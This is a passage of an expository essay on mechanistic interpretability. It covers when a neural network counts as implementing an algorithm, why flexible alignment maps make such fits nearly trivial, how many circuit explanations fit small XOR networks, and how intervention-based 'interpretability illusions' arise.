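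The thing that does the representing also changes with the map. In the hand-built network, it is a couple of neurons. After a rotation, it is something like a region in the space of activations, as the philosopher Nicholas Shea has suggested. For the circuit with D₁ and D₂, Geiger and colleagues say we have to think of it as an operation on the circuit. When A₁ and A₂ match, the circuit represents their sameness in the sense that setting B₁ to 1 would not change the circuit's behavior. This is consistent with their definition, but it stretches the condition that the information be used. The output responds to B₁ only when someone rewrites D₂'s rule, so it is doubtful that the circuit itself uses the information.

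### How precise this makes Chalmers's idea

Chalmers held that a system implements a computation if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. Geiger and colleagues say their definition captures the spirit of this idea, and it is more exact in several respects. The parts of Chalmers's combinatorial automata become variables. His requirement that one state reliably cause the next becomes an equation that must hold for every intervention in a stated set. Interchange intervention accuracy measures how often the predicted outputs follow, and Chalmers's definition did not include such a measure. Because the new definition relates one causal model to another, someone would have to describe a brain as a causal model before applying it, whereas a neural network more or less comes with such a description.

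The two accounts differ most over Chalmers's requirement of separate regions. Constructive abstraction has a similar rule that groups of neurons may not overlap. The hand-built network satisfies this rule, but the trained networks apparently do not, because their two comparisons share neurons. Under Chalmers's original rule, we would have to deny that the trained networks implement the algorithm, even though swapping one comparison has exactly the predicted effect and leaves the other unchanged. That seems a good reason to relax the rule.

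Chalmers did not specify how far to relax it, and Geiger and colleagues make this an explicit choice of 𝒞. If 𝒞 contains only the neurons as they stand, the best match anyone found for the trained networks was 0.73. If it contains rotations, the match is perfect or close to it, but the procedure that stores the first object still fails. Both results are facts about the networks. But if 𝒞 contains every reversible map, the circuit that ignores D₁ also passes, and a recent theorem extends this to nearly any network and any algorithm with the same outputs.

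## Untrained language models that fit an algorithm

If we allow every reversible map, implementing an algorithm becomes very easy. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, which means that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images are countable in this sense.
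- No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the rest of the network give that answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. We can assign each variable of the algorithm to its own neuron, with earlier variables in earlier layers and at least one neuron left over in each layer.
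- The network solves the task.

The second condition is the most demanding. The hand-built network for comparing pairs fails it, because its first layer produces only nine patterns of activation for sixteen inputs. But ordinary networks seem to keep much more information. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer (the usual design for language models) with random weights almost surely produces different activations for different inputs, if we ignore rounding. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through small trained networks and never found two that produced the same activations.

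The third condition can fail in theory because a language model's last layer may be too narrow to single out every word in its vocabulary, but language models seem able to produce all of them in practice.

### How the proof works

Suppose a network has to output the first of two bits, x₁ and x₂. Its hidden layer copies the inputs, so h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and the network outputs 1 if h₁ is above 0.5. A more roundabout algorithm gives the same answers. It sets a variable V to 1 if the bits differ and to 0 if they match, then outputs x₂ if V is 0 and the opposite of x₂ if V is 1.

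Nothing in the network compares the bits, but we can construct an alignment map that makes the algorithm fit. The map re-expresses h₁ and h₂ as two new coordinates, u and w. We use u for V and keep w as the spare. For the four patterns that actual inputs produce, we choose the new coordinates like this:

| Input | h₁, h₂ | u, w | V | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 1 | 0 |
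| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 3, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 | 0 | 1 |

Each new coordinate identifies the whole input by itself, so we can say that V is 0 when u is 1 or 4, and 1 when u is 2 or 3.

Now we run the network on 0, 0 and replace u with its value on 0, 1. This gives u = 2 and w = 1, a pair that no input produces. Since w = 1 means x₂ is 0 and u = 2 means V is 1, the algorithm predicts an output of 1. We have not yet assigned activations to this pair, so we choose some that make the network output 1, such as h₁ = 0.9 and h₂ = 0.3. There are twelve pairs that no input produces. Six need activations with h₁ above 0.5 and six need h₁ below 0.5, and there are infinitely many unused activations on both sides. Once we have assigned activations to all twelve pairs, the network passes every interchange intervention.

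The general proof does this layer by layer. Each input can have its own code because the inputs are countable and the real numbers are not. The codes work only if different inputs still have different activations at that layer. The third condition supplies the patterns for the mixed pairs, since it ensures that the network can produce every answer the algorithm might predict. The fifth condition covers the unmixed pairs, where the network's output is already fixed.

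We worked out the algorithm's predictions ourselves and stored them in the map. The network contributed only its last step, which checks whether h₁ is above 0.5. The circuit with D₁ and D₂ passed in the same way.

A rotation can't do this. Swapping in u from either (0, 1) or (1, 0) would have to raise h₁ from 0 to above 0.5. Because a rotation is linear, swapping in u from (1, 1) would raise h₁ by the sum of those two increases, so the network would output 1, but the algorithm predicts 0.

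### How close this is to Putnam and Chalmers

Geiger and colleagues call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's. It most resembles Putnam's second result, that a system with the right inputs and outputs realises every automaton with those inputs and outputs. Both results require the system's states to be distinct, which Putnam derived from physics and Sutter and colleagues derive from the condition that no layer loses information. The new result is stronger because it also holds under interventions. Putnam's lists describe only states that the system goes through, while the new map also gives the right output when a researcher recombines parts of different runs.

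The theorem also partly resembles Chalmers's argument about a system with an input memory and a dial. A layer that gives each input a different activation pattern is an input memory, at least for a network that takes one input at a time. The layer's unused activation patterns play the role of the dial, which gave Chalmers's system states that no sequence of inputs would reach.

The comparison fails for automata with parts, which Chalmers introduced to block such constructions. He considered a system in which each part keeps a full copy of all the others, and dismissed it because the copies would soon become astronomically long. In the proof, each coordinate does hold a full copy. Their length is not a problem there because a single real number can have infinitely many digits, and because the copies exist only in our re-description of the network. Chalmers also required the parts to be separate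 regions of the physical system, which fixed the effect of recombining them. Under the theorem, we choose that effect by deciding which activations a mixed pair stands for.

Chalmers's original definition excludes these maps because u and w each depend on both neurons, but it excludes simple rotations for the same reason.

### Training the maps

The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues tried to train three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and a program builds a group of neurons for each variable by adding one at a time. An orthogonal map rotates the activations and may also reflect them, which gives it the same power as the rotations in the original distributed alignment search. The third kind is a reversible neural network, whose input can always be recovered from its output. It can bend and fold the space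 of activations, in more complicated ways when it has more layers.

Sutter and colleagues began with networks trained to compare pairs. With orthogonal maps, the algorithm that makes both comparisons again fitted much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones. When the map was a ten-layer reversible network, the algorithm fitted almost perfectly in all three. If we allow such maps, we therefore lose the reason to say that the network compares pairs in one layer and not another. They then gave the networks random weights, and the most complex maps still scored over 80 per cent in the first layer. In the earlier control, no rotation did better than chance on a small random network.

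Another experiment used networks in which the researchers had installed the algorithm. The task involves three pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the middle pair and at least one outer pair match. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then answers "yes" if either check succeeds. The other checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one outer pair matches, then answers "yes" if both checks succeed.

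The researchers trained some networks to follow the first algorithm and others to follow the second. With identity or orthogonal maps, each network's own algorithm scored 1.00 in the layer where the researchers had put it. The other algorithm scored about 0.75 in networks trained on the first algorithm and about 0.65 in those trained on the second. When the maps were reversible networks, both algorithms scored at or near 1.00 in every case, so a flexible map can hide a real difference between two networks. The experiment is weaker evidence for linear maps, because the researchers had assigned each variable to a fixed block of neurons, which training does not usually do, and a linear map is bound to recover such a block.

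### Completing a sentence with the right name

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of language models in several sizes, with copies saved at many stages of training. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Their proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. If it is the first, the algorithm outputs the second name, and otherwise it outputs the first. The scoring considers only these two names, so guessing is right about half the time.

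Sutter and colleagues used models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, and only the two largest learn the task. When the maps were reversible networks, the algorithm fitted the untrained models of all four sizes perfectly or almost perfectly, but it fitted the fully trained versions of the two smaller models less well. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the activations of small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, so a map can recover less about the sentence.

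The theorem doesn't explain the result for untrained models, because a model with random weights doesn't solve the task. The result probably occurs because interchange intervention accuracy counts only runs with a swap. In the example with two bits, the fifth condition mattered only for pairs that no swap had mixed, and these pairs hardly ever affect the score. The map determines which activations the model receives after a swap, so it can make the model output the right name, even though the untrained model does no better than chance without a swap.

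These fits are therefore spurious even by Geiger and colleagues' permissive definition. An algorithm that always gives the right name can't be an abstraction of a model that usually doesn't, because their answers differ even when nobody intervenes. Researchers can catch this by checking the model's ordinary answers as well as the fit's accuracy score. The check doesn't help with a trained model that solves the task, because such a model gives the same answers as every correct algorithm when nobody intervenes.

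The copies saved during training show how much the result depends on the map. The model with 410 million weights starts to learn the task at about step 3,000. With an eight-layer reversible network as the map, the score was almost perfect at every stage, including before training. With a four-layer network, it was almost perfect at most stages but dipped at step 1,000. With one or two layers, it became perfect only as training went on. With orthogonal maps, the score roughly followed the model's skill at the task and came close to perfect only at the end.

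Sutter and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on five more training runs of this model, and most of the reversible maps again fitted perfectly. In one run, the model never learned the task. In another, it learned the task but they found no map that fitted, perhaps because they had not trained the map well enough.

### Where the flexible maps failed

In the pair-comparison networks, no kind of map scored much above 50 per cent for the algorithm that stores the first object and leaves all the comparing to the last step. The networks seemed to keep all the information about their inputs, so the theorem should still apply, and Sutter and colleagues found that the low scores were probably due to a limit on the maps. A reversible network trained on only 1,000 swaps scored over 99 per cent on those swaps, but one trained on 1.28 million never scored above 55 per cent, even on swaps it had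 already seen. The network could memorise a short list of cases but was too small to represent the complicated map that the proof describes.

The failure also reflects how the trained network arranges its activations. Sutter and colleagues measured the smallest distances between the activations for different inputs. In the first layer, inputs with the same two comparison results came roughly twenty times closer together than inputs with different results. The factor was roughly forty-five in the third layer, but only about two for the raw inputs. The trained network therefore places close together the inputs that a map would have to tell apart to recover the first object. During the first half of training, some maps for this algorithm fit fairly well in the third layer, but the fit then got worse.

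Geiger and colleagues write that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn the maps that the theorem guarantees. This is true for the algorithm that stores the first object, but similar maps worked well for the algorithms that compare pairs and on the task of completing sentences with names.

The maps for Pythia failed in a different way. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but contained names used to train the map. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names not used in training, even the complex maps no longer fitted the untrained model with 410 million weights. In the trained model, reversible networks still scored perfectly, and orthogonal maps scored fairly high. The maps for the untrained model had apparently learned how that model happens to encode particular names.

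Testing on new names therefore distinguishes the trained model from the untrained one, which a high score on familiar names does not do. But Sutter and colleagues tested only one algorithm on new names, so we don't know whether the same test would distinguish between two competing explanations of the trained model.

### The dilemma and its precedent

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, but if they allow any map, nearly every correct algorithm fits. Many maps lie between these extremes, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

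The severity of the first problem depends on what counts as linear. Joshua Engels and others found that language models place the days of the week around a circle. Sutter and colleagues cite this study as an example of a non-linear feature, while Geiger and colleagues cite it as an example of a linear feature with several dimensions. Their disagreement is partly about words. A circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can isolate that plane, so an orthogonal map with two dimensions reserved for the day could still swap one day for another. The recurrent networks that store two occurrences of a symbol along the same line are a clearer problem, because no rotation can separate the two occurrences.

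A similar dispute arose over probes, which are small models that researchers train to predict some variable, such as whether a noun is plural, from a network's activations. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain the information. But a powerful probe may compute the variable from other information that the network never uses for that purpose, and a simple probe may miss information that the network does use. Interventions appealed to researchers partly because they test whether a network uses the information. Flexible alignment maps bring the problem back, because the map itself can carry out the algorithm's steps, just as a probe can compute the variable.

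Researchers proposed several fixes for probes. John Hewitt and Percy Liang controlled for how much a probe could memorise. Tiago Pimentel, who also worked on the theorem, and colleagues measured the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov scored probes by description length, which counts both the probe's errors and its complexity. According to Sutter and colleagues, none of these settled the debate.

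### Restricting the maps or pricing them

Researchers could return to linear maps on the grounds that networks represent concepts linearly. Whether a given network does so is a fact about it, and Yang, Saxe and Latham study what that depends on in *How are linear representations learned?* (2026). They consider a network that learns about objects with a shape and a colour. They find the direction from the average activations for circles to the average for squares, first for red objects and then for blue ones. If shape has a single direction, these two directions are parallel. Their measure, α, is the cosine of the angle between the two, so it is 1 when they are parallel and 0 when they are at right angles.

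For a simplified network without functions such as ReLU, Yang and colleagues derive the value of α at the end of training:

α = (1 − √(νₓνᵧ)) / (1 + √(νₓνᵧ))

Here νₓ is the strength of the input variation that depends on the combination of shape and colour, divided by the strength of the input variation that depends on shape alone. The other ratio, νᵧ, is the same measure for the outputs that the network has to learn. α is 0.6 if both ratios are 0.25, and 1 if either is 0.

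Yang and colleagues also find that α is higher in deeper networks, and that ReLU makes it depend more on the inputs and less on the required outputs. When they trained a deep image network, α rose and fell before levelling off well below 1. The formula relies on strong simplifying assumptions, including very symmetrical data. Still, the results suggest that the degree of linearity varies with the data and the network's design, so we can't assume linearity for all networks, though we can measure it in each one.

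Even with a complete set of such measurements, researchers would still have to choose whether to ignore variables that a network stores non-linearly. They can defend ignoring them on the grounds that the next layer can easily use a linear variable. This reason is weaker for information that the network uses only several layers later, after applying ReLU several times.

A second option is to allow complicated maps but penalize their complexity. For the model with 410 million weights, a researcher could report that only the eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly at step 1,000, while a one-layer map was enough by the end. This is a fact about the network once we have fixed the family of maps and the training procedure, and it seems to track something important, since simpler maps become sufficient as the model learns. But we must decide how much to penalize an extra layer, and a different family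 of maps might rank the same algorithms differently.

Sutter and colleagues are cautious about both options. They find the linear hypothesis attractive because the scores of orthogonal maps follow the model's skill, but they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. They also note that an orthogonal map sometimes scores higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to think a particular feature is linear, and otherwise examining how accuracy changes with the map's complexity.

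### Accepting that implementation is cheap

Geiger and colleagues prefer to keep the permissive definition. They accept that a network may implement very many algorithms, but deny that every true claim of implementation explains much. They argue that if causal explanation is about manipulation and control, even a contorted map has no flaw, because we can use it to set one variable of the algorithm without changing the others, and the network's output always matches the algorithm's. Excluding such maps because they are unnatural, or because their variables lack the right content, requires a criterion beyond control.

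They even suggest that the proof could serve as a recipe for controlling a network. They compare the theorem to results showing that any agent with a certain kind of successful behaviour must have a corresponding structure inside it. People usually regard those results as informative rather than threatening.

But the control that the theorem guarantees is less impressive than it sounds. In the example with two bits, we can make the network behave as if it had compared them because we can make it output either answer by setting h₁. The map specifies which answer to produce in each case, and someone who knew only the algorithm and the network's last step could write that part of the map without learning anything about how the network normally gets its answer.

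A claim about implementation can be false even with no restriction on the maps. One example is the claim that the hand-built network compares A₁ with A₃. But if a network meets the theorem's five conditions, every algorithm for the task fits it, so saying that it implements one of them under some map gives no information beyond its outputs.

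## An XOR network with many correct explanations

The theorem about flexible maps no longer applies if researchers may match an algorithm's variables only to neurons whose activations have not been transformed. Most algorithms then fail to match the network, but more than one can still succeed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to let them list the candidate explanations and count the ones that met the field's own criteria.

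Méloux and colleagues borrow the term "identifiable" from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions leave only one possible value for each of its parameters. By analogy, the explanation of a network's behaviour is identifiable if only one explanation meets the criteria. They think most researchers assume that explanations are identifiable, since researchers write about discovering "the circuit" for a task.

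### Two ways to search

Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. An explanation must specify an algorithm built from logic gates and which neurons carry out each gate.

One strategy is to find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. The team listed every possible circuit and ran each one with the rest of the network deleted. Of these, 85 made no errors. The team then searched each of the 85, layer by layer, for thresholds that would turn a neuron's activation into the output of a logic gate. They found 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

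The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that respond to interchange interventions the way the algorithm's variables should. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network. Both achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and the search found 159 ways to place them in the network. The team calls two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different neurons. By that standard, most of the explanations are incompatible with each other.

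As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. The counts for the first strategy are too low, because the team skipped circuits that kept 70 per cent or more of the network.

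When one network had to compute several gates at once, each gate had fewer explanations, although the number stopped falling at about four gates. Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted the network. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Some networks with random weights happened to compute a gate without any training, and these also had several explanations.

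Méloux and colleagues could not list every circuit in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Any valid circuit for the earlier layers could continue into any of these.

### One neuron, two gates

A second XOR network of the same size has 59 perfect circuits. One of them has 24 interpretations, and two of these differ on what the first-layer neurons, P and Q, compute. In one, P computes NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1) and Q computes NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0), while in the other, P computes NOR and Q computes NAND.

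| Inputs | P's activation | Q's activation | P as NAND, Q as NOR | P as NOR, Q as NAND | R | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | above 0.321 | above 0.693 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | −0.003 to 0.321 | 0.230 to 0.693 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | below −0.003 | below 0.230 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

The explanations agree about the rest of the circuit. R, a neuron in the second layer, is 0 only when NAND is 1 and NOR is 0, and the output is the opposite of R. Another second-layer neuron, S, doesn't affect the output in either explanation. Both explanations are right about every neuron on every input, so both pass.

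They can both pass because P and Q each have three levels of activation, like the gate that we can read as AND or OR depending on how we group its voltages. P is above −0.003 exactly when NAND is 1, and above 0.321 exactly when NOR is 1. It remains open which of these two differences in activation matters to the rest of the circuit.

An interchange intervention can test whether P computes NAND or NOR. Suppose we run the circuit on 0, 1 but give P its activation from 0, 0. If P computes NAND, its value is 1 on both inputs, so the output should stay at 1. If P computes NOR, its value changes from 0 to 1, so the output should change to 0. At most one explanation can predict the result correctly. Both passed the first strategy because it only checks values that occur on ordinary inputs. The second strategy uses swaps, and in the same network every algorithm that fitted had AND or NAND in Q, never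 in P. That seems to favour the second explanation, although the swaps were made in the whole network rather than in this circuit alone.

Other interpretations of this circuit differ even less. The 24 use only six combinations of thresholds, and the four versions of each disagree only about combinations of values that no input produces. In one version, the output is 1 whenever R is 0, while in another, S must also be 1. Both versions pass because R and S are never both 0 on an ordinary input, but we could make them both 0 by running the circuit on 1, 1 and giving R its activation from 0, 1. The large totals for the first strategy therefore include many explanations that a few swaps would probably eliminate.

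### What survives the swaps

For the same network, Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas that compute XOR and are at most three gates deep. Fifty-two of them failed the criterion despite giving the right outputs, so the criterion isn't trivial.

The four formulas that passed also amount to only two algorithms. Two of the formulas are "at least one input is 1, and not both" and "it is not the case that both are 1 or that neither is". They use the same neurons and differ only in whether one neuron's value is labelled "at least one" or "neither". This is the same relabelling that turns an equality detector into a difference detector. The other two formulas are likewise versions of each other. They compute XOR and then check again that at least one input is 1, which is redundant.

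It is harder to settle which neuron holds "at least one", because the shorter algorithm gets a perfect score whether we place it in P or in the third neuron of the first layer, T. This means that if we run the network on 0, 0 but give either P or T its activation from 0, 1, the output changes to 1. Each explanation is right about the neuron it mentions but leaves out another that also affects the output, and the score does not penalise the omission. The score also covers changes to only one variable at a time, so it doesn't measure whether the algorithm still predicts the output when we set both variables together.

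A network may also really contain two mechanisms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes underspecification, where there is too little evidence to choose between explanations, from overdetermination, where several pathways are each enough to produce the behaviour. Suppose that two neurons each copy the same input and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Each neuron alone forms a circuit that reproduces the output perfectly, and the two circuits are the same size, so a preference for small circuits can't decide between them. Interventions reveal the redundancy, because when the input is 1, setting one neuron to 0 has no effect on the output, but setting both to 0 changes it to 0. Each neuron can carry the signal, so it is false to claim that either one is the only circuit.

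Researchers disagree about how far this extends to language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats structurally different circuits in models of up to 1.4 billion weights as functionally interchangeable, but the alternative circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less so when it was confident.

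The XOR experiments therefore show that more than one explanation of a network can meet the criteria, but not that every explanation does. They don't support the view that an observer decides which explanations pass, because anyone who repeats the search on the same network with the same criteria will get the same list.

### Whether we need a single explanation

Méloux and colleagues suggest that we may not. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it helps us predict or control the network, and two explanations can both do that. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* develops this view in more detail. An explanation is a simplified model for answering a stated set of questions about a network, and researchers should say which questions, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. They should also check that the same method doesn't find an equally good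 explanation in a network with random weights. (The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to photographs of people in a dead salmon.)

This works only if the surviving explanations agree on the questions we care about. Whether P computes NAND or NOR doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know the network's output on the input (0, 1), but one of those explanations will mislead someone who plans to edit P.

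If we want a single explanation, we need stricter criteria. Preferring the explanation with the fewest parts did not single one out in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. They are more hopeful about requiring researchers to show that whatever they leave out has no effect on the behaviour. This would reject both the explanation that places "at least one" only in P and the one that uses only T, because each omits a neuron that affects the output. We would have to look for an account that covers both neurons. The requirement assumes that we can test the omitted parts, including in combination, which is easy with six hidden neurons but not with billions of weights.

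Explanatory pluralists in the philosophy of science expect the same thing to have several explanations, which usually serve different purposes or describe different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues deliberately excluded such cases by fixing the behaviour to explain and the type of explanation. They offer a closer comparison from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics have different basic quantities but predict the same experimental results. The names "at least one" and "neither" are related in this way because no intervention gives a reason to prefer one over the other, whereas a swap can distinguish the NAND and NOR readings of P.

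### When two interpretations are the same

We could try to generalize this distinction by grouping equivalent explanations of a network. The objective content of an explanation would then be whatever the members of its group have in common. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

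The two formulas that differ only in "at least one" and "neither" are equivalent under this rule if we allow the same translations for both. The formula with the redundant step need not be equivalent to the shorter one, because a network could carry out the shorter one without a neuron for the extra step, although our XOR network implements both. Sun and Toneva describe this kind of non-uniqueness as an overlap between two sets of models, so their rule removes duplicates but can still leave a network with more than one interpretation.

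They also devised a test that doesn't require knowing the interpretations. The researcher takes two models and makes a variant of the first by altering parts that have no effect on its behaviour, so the variant should have the same interpretation. The test measures whether the first model's activations are closer to the variant's or to the second model's. If the two models share an interpretation, both outcomes should be equally likely. The researcher repeats the comparison many times in both directions and gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the models can't be told apart by their activations.

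To check the test, Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four begin by sorting the list, and the other two rely on counting or finding duplicates. They made a hundred networks for each procedure. Pairs of networks with the same procedure scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 across the whole sorting group but only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. The score can therefore detect similarities between different procedures, but someone has to choose the threshold for a high enough score.

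Sun and Toneva prove that the rule's comparison is uninformative unless we first fix the level of detail and the permitted translations. Suppose that two circuits give the same outputs and each has a part that does nothing. A single real number can encode any list of real numbers, so a reversible map can pack all the inner variables of one circuit into the idle part of the other. The two circuits then count as translations of each other. So we can't use the rule to decide which translations to allow, because we must decide that before applying it. The test's guarantees are informative only if each layer's activations and the model's outputs can be recovered from each other, at least roughly, by linear maps.

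### Which changes of variables keep the meaning

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, answer part of the question about translations more exactly. A concept often takes up several coordinates of a network's activations, which they call a block. Under suitable assumptions, some methods can recover each block as a whole but leave the coordinates inside it undetermined, a property called block identifiability. Two researchers could then agree that a block holds an object's shape but describe the inside of the block with different numbers.

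Zaghw and colleagues prove that this disagreement is harmless. We can re-express each block by any reversible function of that block alone, and then shuffle the coordinates as long as we keep track of where each block went. Every algorithm that matched the network block by block will still match it. Any other change of variables breaks the match for at least one algorithm, though it may preserve the match for a particular one.

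A simple example of the failure uses two bits, x₁ and x₂, each in its own block. The new variables are y₁, which is 1 if the bits differ, and y₂, which equals x₂. The change is reversible, but setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁, which isn't an ordinary intervention because it doesn't set y₁ to a chosen value. The map that turned D₁ and D₂ into a comparison of pairs did the same kind of thing. The theorem gives a principled reason to treat such a map as more than a change of notation. It doesn't rule out every non-linear map, because it allows any reversible map within a block.

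They also prove that if two explanations use the same blocks and group each block's values in the same way, they differ only in the names of the values. In the XOR network, we can treat each neuron as a block. "At least one" and "neither" group P's activations in the same way, so they are two names for one grouping. NAND and NOR are different claims about P because NAND groups P's middle level with its highest, while NOR groups it with the lowest.

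All of this assumes we already know the blocks and have an algorithm that matches them exactly. The theorem covers only interventions that set whole blocks, and it does not provide a way to find the blocks in a trained network. In a small experiment, Zaghw and colleagues trained a reference network and ten others to compress and reconstruct artificial data. They excluded six of the ten because they reconstructed the data poorly, and used the known values of the concepts to work out which block was which. They then translated edits to a block from the reference network to the remaining four networks, where the edits had nearly the intended effect, with a normalised squared error of at most 0.012.

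## False features that pass causal tests

In the XOR network, each explanation that passed the swap tests described neurons that affect the output. But a swap can also give the predicted result when the network never does what the explanation describes. Researchers first argued about such cases in 2023, under the name "interpretability illusions".

### A pathway that is normally dormant

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied interchange interventions that swap the activation along one direction and leave everything orthogonal to it unchanged. Such a swap can change the output only if the activation along that direction differs between the two inputs and later steps respond to the change. Makelov and colleagues noticed that a direction can get these two properties from unrelated sources.

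One example is a network that copies its input x. Its hidden layer has three neurons, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The input reaches the output through h₃. The neuron h₁ also equals x, but it is disconnected, because the output does not depend on it. The neuron h₂ is dormant, meaning it is zero on every input but would affect the output if it were not.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and swap in activations from a run on 5. Swapping h₃ changes the output to 5, the correct output for the new input, while swapping h₁ or h₂ alone doesn't change the output. We can also swap along the diagonal halfway between h₁ and h₂. This changes both neurons by the same amount, so the difference in h₁ between the two runs also changes h₂. The hidden layer goes from 1, 0, 1 to 3, 2, 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Judged by outputs alone, the diagonal carries x as well as h₃ does.

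Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and found one in a block of neurons that, according to earlier work, contributes almost nothing to this task. Swapping activations along this direction between prompts reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds, by 46.7 per cent on average. After they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect later steps, the reduction was only 13.5 per cent. Swapping the whole block's activations slightly strengthened the preference.

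The same method worked properly in the main channel just after that block, where it found a direction that reversed the model's preference. The effect was nearly as large after a similar check.

### Whether "illusion" is the right word

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that what Makelov et al. call illusions are discoveries about the network. The directions in which activations vary with the input need not be at right angles to the directions that later weights ignore, so even a good explanation may rely partly on ignored directions.

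They tried to show this with h₃, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the faithful direction in the copying network. Removing the part of h₃ that the output ignores leaves a shorter direction that lies mostly along h₂. Swapping along this shorter direction gives 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ seems to fail the test for illusions.

That result depends on leaving the direction short. If we stretch it back to standard length, as Makelov and colleagues did, the output is 5 and h₃ passes. (Stretching makes the discrepancy smaller, not larger as Wu and colleagues say in a footnote.) But the diagonal also passes. The output depends on only one direction in this layer, and both h₃ and the diagonal reduce to that direction once we remove the parts that don't affect the output, so the test can't tell them apart in this network.

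Wu and colleagues' better argument is that we can redescribe the network. If we rotate the first two coordinates by 45 degrees, the three coordinates contribute x, −x and x to the output. In this description, the diagonal carries a copy of x that another coordinate normally cancels, and the swap works because it changes one copy without the other. Makelov and colleagues had noted this redescription and accept that the labels "disconnected" and "dormant" are artificial in this example.

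For GPT-2, they still prefer the view that the block plays no part in the task. They found an even stronger direction of this kind after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the existence of such directions has little to do with what the block learned. They also doubt that models often contain strong signals that almost exactly cancel. But they admit that a "ground truth" explanation is hard to define, and that their argument assumes the boundaries between a model's components are meaningful.

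The experiment was also open to criticism because the swap in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which Wu and colleagues would call a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that shifts the preference halfway still matters. Their argument is reasonable, but this direction would not have passed a test based on interchange intervention accuracy.

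In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), Satchel Grant and colleagues show that common interventions push networks into states outside their normal range. This is harmless for some claims, but it can also activate hidden pathways and so support false ones. They had no principled way to tell the harmless cases from the misleading ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that this is hard partly because nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

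### A gender neuron that seems to control a verb

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues avoid this problem with a thought experiment in which we do know the answer. They start with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, then add a neuron to one layer. The neuron records the subject's gender and has no outgoing weights, so the enlarged model gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

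They then propose an absurd algorithm that no part of the model uses, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. It would produce "the man next to the counter is" but "the woman next to the counter are".

We can put illustrative numbers on the example. Suppose that the gender neuron is at −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and that a separate direction for number is at −1 for both, since both are singular. The verb is plural if the number reading is clearly positive. We run the model on "man" and swap in activations from "woman":

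| What we swap | Gender | Number | Verb |
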